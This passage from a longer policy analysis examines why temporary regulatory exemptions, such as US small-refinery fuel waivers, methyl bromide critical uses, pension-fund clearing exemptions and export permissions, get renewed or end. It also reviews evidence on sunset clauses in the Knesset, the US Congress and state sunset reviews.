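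Petitions rose too, from 14 to 37. Several people in the industry told GAO that the extra grants for 2016 had encouraged more refineries to apply. So when few holders apply, it may only be because they expect a refusal.

A new administration then tried to end the exemptions altogether. In 2022 EPA refused 105 petitions from 39 refineries, arguing that refineries recover the cost of credits by charging more for fuel. By that reasoning, no small refinery could ever qualify. The refusals included 31 petitions for 2018 that EPA had previously granted, although the agency did not make those refineries hand in any more credits for that year (Voegele 2022, *EPA*). EPA refused another 26 petitions in 2023.

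The exemptions came back in two steps. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the 2022 refusals, mainly because EPA had not shown that each refinery recovered its costs. In August 2025, under another new administration, EPA decided 175 petitions in one batch and granted 140 at least in part.

EPA has now granted 183 of the 219 petitions for the years 2019 to 2025, or 84 per cent. The figure is 61 per cent if each half exemption counts as half. As of August 2022, by contrast, it had approved only 121 of the 346 petitions filed for 2011 to 2021, or 35 per cent, which made refusal look like the normal outcome.

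These figures are shares of petitions and not strictly continuation rates, because a refinery can skip a year and return. Outsiders also could not track individual refineries for most of the period, because EPA treated petitioners' names as confidential until 2022.

The swings fit Oh's account, in which renewal depends on who decides. But the appeals court had ruled against the refusals before the government changed, so even an administration that disliked the exemptions would have had to reconsider the refusals.

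### What a refinery has to prove

Formally, every petition starts afresh. The refinery sends EPA three quarters of financial data for the year in question, and the Department of Energy scores it. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2020 report *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*, a petition must also give the date by which the refinery expects to comply. But a refinery that misses that date can apply again.

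The scoring method dates from 2011, and GAO found it badly flawed. The department had collected no comparable data on larger refineries, so it could not tell whether a small refinery's hardship was disproportionate. It had never scored five of the 16 measures it considered important. Three others, which had no scoring guidance, determined half of each recommendation.

EPA still believes that refiners generally recover the cost of credits, and it concedes that the scoring "likely overestimates" the burden by assuming that they recover none. It uses the scores anyway because it lacks the local price data to work out what each refinery recovers. But GAO found that in the trades with the greatest difference in size between buyer and seller, the smaller party got a price about 2.4 per cent worse on average. Whether that is enough to cause real hardship is unclear.

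So each year's decision depends on a cost that nobody has measured well. When EPA presumed that refineries recovered this cost, it denied every petition. When it dropped that presumption, it granted most of them. Similarly, if the food agency asked the dairy every year whether inspection was a hardship but couldn't check the answer, its decision would depend on who had the burden of proof.

The law gives EPA 90 days to decide, but GAO found that EPA missed the deadline in 190 of 214 decisions. Delay did not benefit refineries as clearly as holdover benefited the coach builders. One refinery bought credits in case EPA refused, received its exemption ten business days before the credits expired, and lost $16 million on them. Others bought no credits and risked having to obtain them quickly if EPA refused.

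Unpredictable exemptions may also have discouraged refineries from preparing to comply, although exemptions were supposed to give them time to do so. Representatives of one refinery told GAO that small refineries avoided major investments in blending because inconsistent exemptions made it too hard to recover the money.

### May an exemption return after it lapses?

Many refineries had gone a year or more without an exemption before they petitioned again. Renewable fuel producers challenged three exemptions granted after such gaps, for the Cheyenne and Woods Cross refineries in 2016 and the Wynnewood refinery in 2017. The outcome depended on the meaning of the word "extension", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Holds Small Refineries Remain Eligible for Renewable Fuel Standard Exemptions* (2021).

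In January 2020 a federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, sided with the producers. It reasoned that an exemption must exist before it can be extended, so a refinery that had gone even one year without an exemption could no longer get an extension. The court thought this reading would move small refineries towards compliance over time, as Congress intended.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2021, in *HollyFrontier Cheyenne Refining v. Renewable Fuels Association*. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, reasoned that an extension can follow a lapse. He gave the example, quoted in The Texas Lawbook, of a student who asks for an extension on a term paper after the deadline, and noted that Congress had "extended" some pandemic benefits after they had lapsed. He also wrote that the words "at any time" suggested a refinery could apply in one year and not another.

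Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought the majority had chosen an unusual meaning of "extend". Her example was a hotel guest, who can extend a visit by staying a few more days but cannot extend one that ended last year. EPA "cannot 'extend' an exemption that a refinery no longer has", she wrote in a passage quoted by Courthouse News.

Both are ordinary uses of the word "extension". Congress regularly revives expired tax breaks and calls the result an extension, which supports Gorsuch's reading. The majority also had a good answer to the argument that Congress meant the exemptions to end quickly. Even under the producers' reading, a refinery could keep its exemption forever by renewing it every year.

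Still, the two readings lead to very different numbers. If a lapse had ended eligibility for good, the number of exempt refineries could never have risen. EPA granted seven exemptions for 2015, so at most seven refineries could have qualified for either 2016 or 2017. EPA granted 19 exemptions for 2016 and 35 for 2017.

But a rule that punishes gaps also rewards holders for applying every year, whether or not they need relief. After the Tenth Circuit's decision, refineries filed 52 petitions for earlier years, some as far back as 2011. Zimmerman reported in *EPA Dashboard Confirms 52 “Gap Year” Waiver Requests* that the biofuel industry saw these as an attempt to create an unbroken history of waivers after the fact. Later in 2020, EPA refused 54 such petitions, partly because the refineries had already complied in those years, Zimmerman reported in *RFA Pleased Gap Year Petitions Being Denied*.

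Petitions are still limited to refineries that received the original exemption before 2011, so the group cannot grow. In August 2026 EPA turned away one refinery because it had never sent the letter that the original exemption required, and another because it had become too large.

### Making other refiners pay

For years, most exemptions reduced the amount of renewable fuel the law required. EPA usually granted them after setting the year's percentages and did not ask other refiners to make up the difference. Biofuel producers lost sales and were organised enough to sue.

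In March 2026 EPA added 70 per cent of the volumes exempted for 2023 to 2025 to other companies' obligations for 2026 and 2027. It had to estimate the 2025 volume, and Argus Media's *EPA grants 18 full refinery biofuel exemptions* reported that it had expected to exempt 990 million credits but exempted 1.76 billion, about 8 per cent of that year's total requirement. The agency plans to propose moving the entire difference to other refiners.

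This protects the biofuel target and gives large refiners a direct reason to oppose their smaller rivals' exemptions. A 2026 amendment to the House farm bill would reform the exemptions. Refineries keep applying, and EPA had 13 petitions pending on 19 November 2026, according to Biomass Magazine's *EPA*.

### An emergency every summer

Waivers for E15, gasoline with 15 per cent ethanol, have a much shorter time limit. The Clean Air Act restricts how easily gasoline may evaporate in summer, because the vapour contributes to smog. Congress set a looser evaporation limit for gasoline with 10 per cent ethanol. EPA extended that looser limit to E15 in 2019, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that EPA had no power to do so. The ruling would have kept E15 off sale in most of the country each summer.

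The act lets EPA waive fuel rules for up to 20 days during an "extreme and unusual" supply problem that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. EPA used this power for E15 in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted oil markets, and renewed the waiver until the summer limits ended on 15 September. It has repeated the waivers every year since. The summer season begins on 1 May for fuel suppliers and lasts 138 days, so covering all of it takes seven consecutive waivers.

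EPA must find an emergency each time it issues a waiver, and oil markets have had real shocks in these years. But when officials expect a shortage to last all summer, it is hard to call it unforeseeable by the seventh waiver, and harder still by the fourth summer. The 20-day limit has added paperwork but has not ended the waivers.

Eight Midwestern states found a permanent solution. Their governors asked EPA to remove the looser limit for gasoline with 10 per cent ethanol, so that it and E15 would meet the same standard and suppliers could make one base gasoline for both. EPA agreed in 2024, and the change began to take effect in 2025. A permanent solution for the rest of the country would need an act of Congress. In May 2026, two Republican members, Scott Perry and Chip Roy, were still arguing against year-round E15 in an article that the Congressional Research Service lists.

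### Emergency pesticides

Section 18 of the US pesticide law lets EPA allow an unapproved use of a pesticide when a state faces an "urgent, non-routine situation". Most of these exemptions last up to a year. For a second or third year, the state can often certify that the emergency continues instead of reapplying in full. If the manufacturer has not filed a complete application for ordinary approval after three years (five for some minor crops), EPA presumes that it is not making reasonable progress towards approval.

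Some emergency exemptions have been renewed for years. In 2018, 18 states had emergency permission to spray sulfoxaflor, an insecticide very toxic to bees, on cotton or sorghum. Twelve of them had received it for at least four years in a row, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group. The exemptions ended because EPA gave both uses ordinary approval in 2019.

EU countries can permit an unapproved pesticide for up to 120 days if they cannot contain a danger by any other reasonable means. That is long enough for a planting season, and a country can permit the pesticide again the next year. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe counted 236 such permissions for banned substances between 2019 and 2022. Almost half were for neonicotinoids, insecticides that the EU had restricted because they harm bees.

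A country that repeatedly grants emergency permissions is not necessarily abusing them. In 2021 the EU's food safety agency reviewed 17 emergency permissions for neonicotinoids on sugar beet and concluded that all were justified, because farmers lacked good alternatives. The European Commission can also stop a country from repeating a permission, as it did with Lithuania and Romania in 2020.

The EU's Court of Justice then blocked the most common use of the 120-day power. In January 2023, in a case from Belgium, it ruled that a country cannot use the power to allow seeds treated with a pesticide when EU law has expressly banned that treatment, however strong the need. The court did not examine whether Belgian beet growers faced an emergency. Within days, France dropped its plan to allow treated sugar-beet seeds for a third year.

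After leaving the EU, Britain gave sugar-beet growers permission to use seed treated with a neonicotinoid in each year from 2021 to 2024, but only if a scientific forecast of virus levels passed a set threshold. The forecast was below the threshold in 2021, so growers could not use the seed that year, but it passed in each of the next three years. A new government refused permission for 2025.

### Two years from the president

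The 2025 exemptions from limits on toxic air pollution required the least evidence. Under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, if the president finds that the technology to comply is unavailable and that an exemption serves national security, the president can exempt an industrial site for up to two years. The president can renew the exemption any number of times, for up to two years each time, and must report each one to Congress.

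In March 2025 EPA invited companies to request exemptions by email. President Trump exempted dozens of coal-fired power plants that April, and later that year he exempted chemical plants, sterilisers of medical equipment, iron-ore processors, copper smelters and coke ovens. Environmental groups challenged the exemptions in court. They had a strong argument against the coal plant exemptions, because EPA had found in 2024 that most of the coal plants already met the stricter limit on soot-like particles.

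The two-year exemptions generally start on the date a site would have had to comply, so the coal plants' exemptions were due to last until July 2029. They may never need renewal, because EPA repealed the stricter limits for coal plants in February 2026. The other industries' two-year exemptions cannot expire before 2027.

### Was the need proved again?

| Exemption | Longest single term | What another term requires | How far officials test the need again |
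|---|---|---|---|
| Small refineries | One year | A new petition showing hardship | New finances each year, but a disputed scoring method from 2011 |
| Summer E15 | 20 days | A new finding of an unforeseeable supply problem | EPA makes the finding itself, up to seven times a summer |
| US emergency pesticides | Usually one year | A new application, or a certificate that the emergency continues | Less in the second and third years than in the first |
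| EU emergency pesticides | 120 days | A new national permission | Varies by country, with possible review by the Commission |
| Air toxics | Two years | New findings by the president | No renewals yet |

Shorter waivers were no more likely to end. The 20-day fuel waivers have come back every summer. Britain granted its pesticide permission a year at a time, and in the first year growers could not use the product because a measurement fell below the required level. The difference was that the British government had set that level in advance and growers did not control the measurement. Users of methyl bromide, a fumigant that damages the ozone layer, likewise had to justify their exemptions to an international panel. Small refineries also had to prove their need every year, but EPA changed the standard of proof at least four times.

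## Which long-running exemptions did end, and what ended them?

American farmers who wanted to keep using the fumigant methyl bromide had to prove their need every year, as small refineries do. Unlike the refineries' exemptions, the farmers' shrank steadily, from 9,553 tonnes in 2005 to zero in 2017.

Growers inject methyl bromide into the soil to kill pests before planting. At least half of the gas escapes into the air, where it damages the ozone layer, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, developed countries agreed to stop making and importing methyl bromide by 2005, except for exempted uses. American law had set a deadline of 2001, but Congress postponed it in 1998 to match the treaty.

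### Asking permission every year

The treaty's parties allowed an exemption for a "critical use" only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt the market and no substitute was technically and economically feasible. Countries also had to show that they were researching substitutes and that existing stocks would not meet the need.

Each round took up to three years. For the 2016 season, EPA invited applications in May 2013 and consulted the Department of Agriculture, according to its final rule in the Federal Register (2015). The US government sent its request to the treaty's secretariat in January 2014. An international technical committee questioned the request and made interim recommendations in May 2014, and the parties agreed on the amounts in November. EPA then took public comments and issued the rule in October 2015. Producers could not carry unused allowances into the next year.

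The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises the treaty's parties. Its *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) states that the committee could recommend less than a country requested if substitutes existed or if the country had not shown that they didn't. The table combines TEAP's figures for the United States with EPA's count of the gas left over from before the ban.

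| Year | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved | Old stock at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 9,974 |
| 2006 | 9,386 | 8,082 | 7,941 |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 6,458 |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 4,271 |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 3,064 |
| 2010 | 3,299 | 3,235 | 1,803 |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 1,249 |
| 2012 | 1,188 | 994 | 627 |
| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 357 |
| 2014 | 442 | 442 | 158 |
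| 2015 | 377 | 377 | – |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | – |
| 2017 | 3 (withdrawn) | 0 | – |

From 2005 to 2016 the parties approved 88 per cent of the tonnage the United States requested, about the same as the share of expiring tax breaks that Congress continued. The exemption ended anyway because the requests fell by an average of 29 per cent a year.

The exempted amounts fell as growers of one crop after another switched to substitutes. Tomato growers had approval for 2,476 tonnes in 2006, 54 tonnes in 2012 and none after that. When regulators approved a new substitute, EPA cut the amount it allowed. The American request covered seventeen sectors for 2006 and one for 2017. The EU's drop from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to none in 2009 also made it harder to argue that no substitute existed.

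Sectors could apply again after a gap, as small refineries can. More than a dozen sectors no longer on the list reapplied for 2016, including Florida tomato growers and golf course superintendents. EPA found that all of them had workable substitutes and left them out of its request.

The fall in approved tonnages overstates how fast farmers gave up the gas in the early years, because farmers were also using up old stock. At the end of 2004 that stock was 12,994 tonnes, more than the exemption for 2005. By 2014 both the stock and the exemption were small, and about a fifth of the gas produced or imported for critical uses that year went unsold. The decline in use was therefore real by then.

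The last American exemption request was for 3.2 tonnes of methyl bromide to fumigate dry-cured hams. The government withdrew it, even though EPA doubted that ham producers would have a feasible substitute by the end of 2016. *Methyl Bromide and the Montreal Protocol* (Arling 2015) cites the treaty's condition about existing stocks as the reason. The exemption for new production ended before the producers had a substitute, but EPA let them keep using leftover gas with no end date.

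Neither the treaty nor American law set a final date for critical uses. By 2024 the only remaining request worldwide came from a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where concern about groundwater ruled out the main chemical substitutes. Its allowance had stayed at about five tonnes a year for a decade, which suggests annual review achieves little while users have no alternative. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes for 2025. No country requested an allowance in 2026, and TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) declared the phase-out of these uses complete.

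A second methyl bromide exemption lets countries fumigate goods against quarantine pests, or before export, without asking the treaty's parties for approval each year. It has no end date, and reported use in 2024 was about 8,000 tonnes, roughly what the parties approved for American critical uses in 2006. The two exemptions are not perfectly comparable, because importing countries often require fumigation and methyl bromide may be needed against some quarantine pests for a long time. But TEAP also found that several safer treatments work at least as well for ordinary pre-export fumigation. Exporters who use the gas for that purpose do not have to show that those treatments would fail.

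### Pension funds in Britain and the EU

After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU required many firms to put their derivatives trades through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and covers the loss if one of them defaults. To protect itself, the clearing house demands cash whenever a trade loses value. Pension funds use derivatives such as interest rate swaps to guard against changes in interest rates, but they keep most of their money in bonds and shares. A sudden demand for cash could force them to sell some of these assets.

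EU lawmakers exempted pension funds from clearing while the industry looked for a way to supply the cash needed for it at short notice. According to *Why did UK keep the pension fund clearing exemption?*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, this search was one of the main reasons the exemption kept being extended.

| Decision | New end date |
|---|---|
| Original EU law, 2012 | August 2015 |
| European Commission, 2015 | August 2017 |
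| European Commission, 2016 | August 2018 |
| New EU law, 2019 | June 2021 |
| European Commission, 2021 | June 2022 |
| European Commission, 2022 | June 2023, when it ended in the EU |
| UK government, 2023 | June 2025, in the UK only |
| UK government, 2025 | None |

The 2012 law that created the EU's exemption let the Commission extend it only twice, by three years in total. When the second extension ran out in August 2018, lawmakers had not finished a replacement, so the exemption lapsed for ten months. The EU's markets regulator asked national authorities not to prioritize enforcement. The cap applied only to the Commission, so lawmakers were able to restore the exemption in 2019, with a new cap of two one-year extensions.

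In June 2022 the Commission concluded that funds could be ready within a year and used its last extension. Lawmakers did not intervene again, so the second cap stayed in place.

Britain copied the EU exemption into its own law when it left, but let the Treasury extend it by up to two years at a time, with no overall cap. In January 2025 the Treasury decided to keep it "for the longer term", according to the law firm Travers Smith. It accepted that clearing would leave pension schemes less able to invest for growth, and that they could not raise the cash for clearing without risking a cut to members' benefits. Simmons & Simmons' *Future of the pension fund clearing exemption under UK EMIR* (2025) reported that most respondents to the Treasury's call for evidence wanted the exemption made permanent.

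The new regulations removed the pension fund clearing exemption's end date and the Treasury's power to extend it, which the Treasury no longer needed, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The draft Pension Fund Clearing Obligation Exemption (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The minister Emma Reynolds told MPs that the government would no longer have to renew the exemption every two years (Hansard, *Draft Pension Fund Clearing Obligation Exemption (Amendment) Regulations 2025 Debate*, 2025). The Treasury has promised to keep the policy under review and may reassess it if markets change, according to mallowstreet's *LDI*, but it has set no date for doing so.

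The cap only partly explains why the outcomes differed, since the EU had already passed legislation to go beyond an earlier one. Timing probably mattered as well. The Commission granted its last extension three months before the British government's "mini-budget" of September 2022 sharply raised interest rates on government bonds. British pension funds then had to find large amounts of collateral within days, and their forced sales of bonds pushed rates higher still. This gave the Treasury good reason to fear more cash calls.

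Still, EU pension funds have had to clear their trades since June 2023, so the obstacle in Britain is mostly cost. The lack of cash arrangements justified the exemption, but the exemption also gave banks and clearing houses less reason to build them.

The EU also has a permanent exception to its own clearing rule. Since December 2024, EU banks have been able to trade with foreign pension schemes without clearing the trades if those schemes are exempt in their home countries, as British ones are.

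### Shipping lines lose a special rule

EU competition law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. From 1995, a regulation exempted consortia of container shipping lines, which share space on each other's ships. The original argument was that fuller ships would lower costs and that customers would get a fair share of the savings, according to Macfarlanes' *European Commission removes safe harbour for shipping liners* (2023).

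The Commission adopted the most recent version of the EU antitrust exemption for cargo shipping in 2009 and extended it in 2014 and 2020. It covered consortia with a combined market share below 30 per cent if they did not fix prices or divide up markets, as MarineLink's *Cargo Shipping to Lose EU Antitrust Exemption from 2024* (2023) reported.

In August 2022 the Commission began to review how the exemption had worked since 2020. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not extend block exemption regulation for liner shipping consortia* reported that the Commission consulted the industry and other regulators and used an independent study. The shipping lines' customers had paid very high freight rates during the pandemic, and their trade associations had pressed for a review.

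The European Commission found that the antitrust exemption for liner shipping consortia had saved carriers little money between 2020 and 2023. Few consortia qualified for it. The exemption was also supposed to help smaller carriers cooperate with each other and compete with the largest lines, but they were finding this harder, according to PortCalls' *EC ends liner shipping consortia antitrust exemption*. In October 2023 the Commission announced that it would let the exemption expire on 25 April 2024.

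Britain had inherited the same exemption with the same end date. Its competition authority, the CMA, made its own assessment and decided in February 2024 not to recommend a replacement, according to its *Liner Shipping Consortia Block Exemption Regulation*. It reached the same conclusion as the first regulator, whose findings it could read.

The evidence gave the Commission a good reason to end the exemption, and ending it caused fairly little disruption. Shipping lines may still share vessels if their agreement satisfies ordinary competition law, but they have lost the automatic protection and must now judge for themselves whether they comply. If the dairy's waiver ended on those terms, the dairy could keep its sensor as long as it was prepared to defend it in court.

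### From drone exemptions to a drone rule

Commercial drone exemptions in the United States ended because most operators no longer needed them. Aviation rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board made little sense for a small camera drone. In 2012 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write a suitable rule and let it approve some drone flights in the meantime. The FAA granted the first exemptions for commercial filming to six film and television companies in September 2014. Within two years it had granted more than 5,000 exemptions, most of them valid for two years.

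The general rule took effect in August 2016. It allowed commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, normally in daylight, below 400 feet and within the operator's sight. Operators had to pass a knowledge test, whereas the exemptions had required a pilot's licence. Exemption holders could switch to the new rule or keep flying under their exemptions until they expired.

The FAA took two years to replace its exemptions with a rule, while truck regulators took thirty years to do so for drivers with poor sight in one eye. One likely reason is that thousands of similar applications gave the FAA its own motive to stop deciding them one at a time. It also limited the rule to fairly simple flights and left the harder ones to new waivers. Many operators then obtained waivers to fly at night, and in 2021 the FAA added night flying to the rule, with conditions on training and lighting.

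So the individual exemptions ended, but the release from the older aviation rules became permanent and much wider.

### A permission without an end date is withdrawn

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory-chip makers, already had large factories there, so the US government exempted them for one year. In October 2023 it extended the exemption indefinitely by widening their status as "validated end-users", which let suppliers ship most American equipment to the factories without a licence.

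The indefinite permission lasted little more than two years. On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced that the permission would end in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). The agency objected that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. It offered no evidence that equipment had been diverted.

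The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) was a small legal step that removed three names from a list: Samsung's company in China, SK Hynix's, and a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. A committee of officials made the decision, and the law did not require advance notice or public comment. The rule took effect on 31 December 2025, and the agency estimated it would lead to about 1,000 extra licence applications a year.

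Congress had to pass a law to repeal the permanent tax deduction for energy-efficient buildings, but officials could end the chip-plant permission on their own. Removing the permission's end date had therefore given the companies less security than it seemed to. Ending it took only a new administration that saw it as an unfair advantage for foreign firms, which fits Oh's account better than Gersen's.

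The factories stayed open. The agency said it would license what they needed to keep running but would not let them expand or upgrade. Samsung and SK Hynix both received annual licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. Nam (2026) adds in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that the licences limit quantities. The permission went from one year to indefinite, then back to one year on stricter terms.

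In November 2026 American officials were holding up equipment for SK Hynix's Dalian plant. The company wanted to put it in an existing empty room, but officials saw a possible expansion. SK Hynix argued that more production in Dalian would help pay for the memory-chip factories it plans in New York, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The company would not have had to make that argument if it had indefinite permission, but now it can make it every year.

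### What the endings share

This section covers only exemptions that ended, so it does not indicate how often exemptions end. A feature these exemptions share may be just as common among exemptions that lasted.

Most holders could afford to operate without the exemption. Tomato growers had other fumigants, shipping lines could rely on ordinary competition law, drone operators had the new rule, and the chip factories had annual licences. The H1N1 flu authorizations mostly fit this pattern, because the main products had ordinary approval or could get it. By contrast, the British Treasury kept the pension exemption because it thought funds could not yet afford clearing.

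But small refineries can also comply, by buying credits, and they still receive exemptions. The difference may be what applicants must prove and who judges the proof. A methyl bromide user had to show that no substitute would work, and specialists and foreign governments with little stake in American strawberry harvests reviewed the claim. They could check it against field trials and the experience of countries that had already stopped using methyl bromide. EPA decides the refineries' petitions itself, with much weaker data.

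No accident ended any of these exemptions. The methyl bromide and shipping cases support Gersen's view that evidence can end an exemption even when its holders are well organised, though in both cases most holders had less and less to lose from the change. The chip-plant permission ended without new evidence, when its holders still valued it highly.

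## Do sunset clauses and mandatory reviews change the outcome?

An end date may make a law easier to pass, make legislators review it, or make it end. Supporters of sunset clauses often claim all three effects, but a parliament could accept a law only because it was temporary and then extend it for fifty years without checking its effects. Researchers have counted outcomes across whole groups of measures to see how common that is.

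Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) studied 68 temporary laws of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in *שעתן היפה של הוראות־השעה?* (in Hebrew). They examined how each law set its end date, whether it required an evaluation and what happened afterwards, and read committee records to see how members argued. They do not claim that the laws are representative.

### Most of the Israeli laws expired

By March 2016, 53 of the 68 laws had expired. Thirty of the 68 (44%) had been extended at least once, and about 20 of those 30 (two-thirds) had been extended again. The extension rate would rise in this way if the laws with the weakest support expired first.

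The average law lasted five years. The 46 laws that named a definite date or period had an average initial term of about twenty months. Five of the laws still in force in 2016 were more than ten years old. One of them, from 2003, bars family reunification between Israelis and residents of the Palestinian territories. The Knesset passed it for one year, and by mid-2018 the authorities had amended or extended it nineteen times.

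It was hard even to tell which laws had expired. The Knesset's database listed 23 of the 68 as in force and a commercial database listed 18, but the researchers counted 15 when they checked each end date.

The share of temporary laws that expired also overstates how many policies ended. Some expired because the single event they dealt with was over, and others because a permanent law replaced them. In 2001, for example, the Knesset set up a trial of voluntary national service for men, and five years later it made the scheme permanent.

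### Extending first and evaluating later

The national service law set no criteria for judging the trial. When the government asked for more time in 2004, it called the scheme a success. The welfare ministry's lawyer wanted to keep the scheme temporary so that ministers could look at the cost again, and a finance ministry official objected that too many volunteers dropped out. The committee's chairman accused the official of inventing a new test after the event.

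Only nine of the 68 laws had a clause on evaluation, and most of those clauses required just a periodic report. Even among the twelve laws that the Knesset passed as experiments, six had no evaluation clause.

Israel's 1999 ban on human cloning did provide for expert advice. The Knesset made the ban temporary so that members would have to return to the subject as the science changed. In December 2003, with the ban about to expire, the committee's chairwoman complained that the experts had not told the Knesset that parts of the law needed fixing, even though everyone had known the end date. The process went better in 2016, when the experts described new cloning techniques and the Knesset widened the ban to cover them.

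Israel's law regulating the book trade, which began as a three-year trial in 2013, had the most careful evaluation clause. It created an advisory committee, required annual reports on prices and competition, and tied any extension to the results. A new culture minister, Miri Regev, opposed the law and appointed a second committee to study it. That committee advised letting the trial finish, with some changes. Regev had the law repealed early anyway, and Knesset members received the committee's findings only just before the hearing. The change of minister decided the outcome despite the evaluation clause, as Oh's account would predict.

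A temporary provision in Israel that closely resembles a safety waiver allowed security guards to take their work guns home after a shift, instead of leaving them with their employer as they had before. Public security ministers repeatedly extended it for five years on their own authority, according to *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020). In August 2020, a Supreme Court judge asked the state's lawyer how long a temporary provision remains temporary. A gun control campaigner said that nobody had collected data on the provision's effects.

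### Do end dates help laws pass?

Between 1988 and 2018, the Knesset passed 86.9 per cent of government bills with temporary provisions, compared with 67.3 per cent of all government bills. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit caution that the temporary provisions may not explain the difference, since governments may choose temporary terms for bills that would pass anyway.

Committee records show people accepting a law because it was temporary. One member, Moshe Gafni, opposed a permanent ban on family reunification but supported a temporary one. In 2006 the transport minister, Shaul Mofaz, wanted a road-safety authority outside the ministry, while the prime minister and many colleagues wanted it inside. Mofaz won them over by proposing a five-year law with an assessment after four years.

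An end date can also help people avoid a decision they are able to make. The finance and welfare ministries once proposed a three-year law on electronic tagging because they disagreed about a permanent one. Gafni, the committee chair, rejected the temporary law. Gafni said the ministries had failed to agree for eight months, then settled in two and a half days once the committee threatened to block the bill.

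Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel looked for the same effect in the 110th US Congress (2007 to 2009). *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes their results. In a random sample of 1,025 bills, about 31 per cent had a time limit. Congress passed 13 per cent of the temporary bills and 5 per cent of the permanent ones, so slightly more than half of the sampled bills that became law were temporary.

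Some of that gap must come from the kinds of bill involved. A bill that funds a programme for two years is temporary by nature, and Congress may pass it because the programme needs money. Fagan and Bilgel used a statistical model to separate the effect of the clause from the effect of the kind of bill, and estimated that adding a sunset clause to a permanent bill raises its chance of passing by about 60 per cent. Taken as a relative increase, that would turn a 5 per cent chance into 8 per cent. But they built the model on the assumption that temporary laws take less political effort to enact, which is part of what it is supposed to test.

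Underhill and Ayres avoided the problem of differing bills by running an experiment. In autumn 2019 they randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a proposed law on either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and it was either permanent, due to expire on a set date, or due to expire depending on an evaluation of its effects. That made eighteen versions, with about 91 readers each.

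The sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws and more likely to think the sponsors meant well, but they did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises.

The difference between liberals and conservatives may not hold in other cases. Liberals may have cared more about overdoses and Medicaid, and Republicans held the White House and the Senate at the time. The experiment also measured the opinions of people who had nothing to trade. Mofaz's colleagues knew they could reopen the argument in five years, whereas survey respondents would have no vote then.

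The evidence suggests that an end date can help a law pass when a few people with the power to block it are undecided. It gives little reason to think that an end date makes a law more popular with the public.

### Fifty years of state sunset reviews

In 1976 Colorado passed the first modern state law that set end dates for government bodies and required a review before each date. By 1982, 36 states had passed similar laws. These laws usually cover licensing boards, such as those for barbers or plumbers, though some states review whole departments. Legislative staff or state auditors examine the body, and the legislature then decides whether to renew it, merge it or let it close. Reviews typically come every four to twelve years.

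*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collects the results for eleven states. It was written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University.

| State | Years | Reviews | Bodies or laws ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 | 6% |
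| Nevada | 2012 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 2012 | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Washington and Hawaii | 2007–2014 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware | 2007–2014 | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| All eleven | | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio accounts for three-quarters of the endings because it reviews many small boards and short-lived committees. The other states ended about 11 per cent of the bodies they reviewed. At that rate, half of the bodies would still exist after six reviews, which would take 24 years on a four-year cycle and 72 years on a twelve-year cycle.

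Reviews lead to changes in a body or law more often than to its abolition. In a sample of fifteen reports, which Baugus and Bose call unscientific, states renewed seven bodies or laws with significant changes, renewed five without significant changes, abolished two, and postponed a decision on one.

Some abolitions also leave the regulation in place. A 2002 review in Maryland concluded that the state should keep regulating electrolysis, a method of hair removal, but that too few practitioners remained to support a separate board. Maryland closed the board and gave its work to a committee under the Board of Nursing. A count of abolished boards would include this one, even though electrologists still had to follow the state's rules.

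### Texas

Texas has a permanent Sunset Advisory Commission with its own staff. Between 2006 and 2013, 14 of its 79 reviews led to abolition and 65 to renewal. A study for the Nevada legislature estimated that the Texas reviews saved $783.7 million over the 27 years to 2009 and cost $28.6 million, or about $27 saved for each dollar spent. The savings averaged only $29 million a year in a state that spends tens of billions, and the estimate relies on official forecasts of each bill's effects. A separate comparison by Jonathan Waller found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

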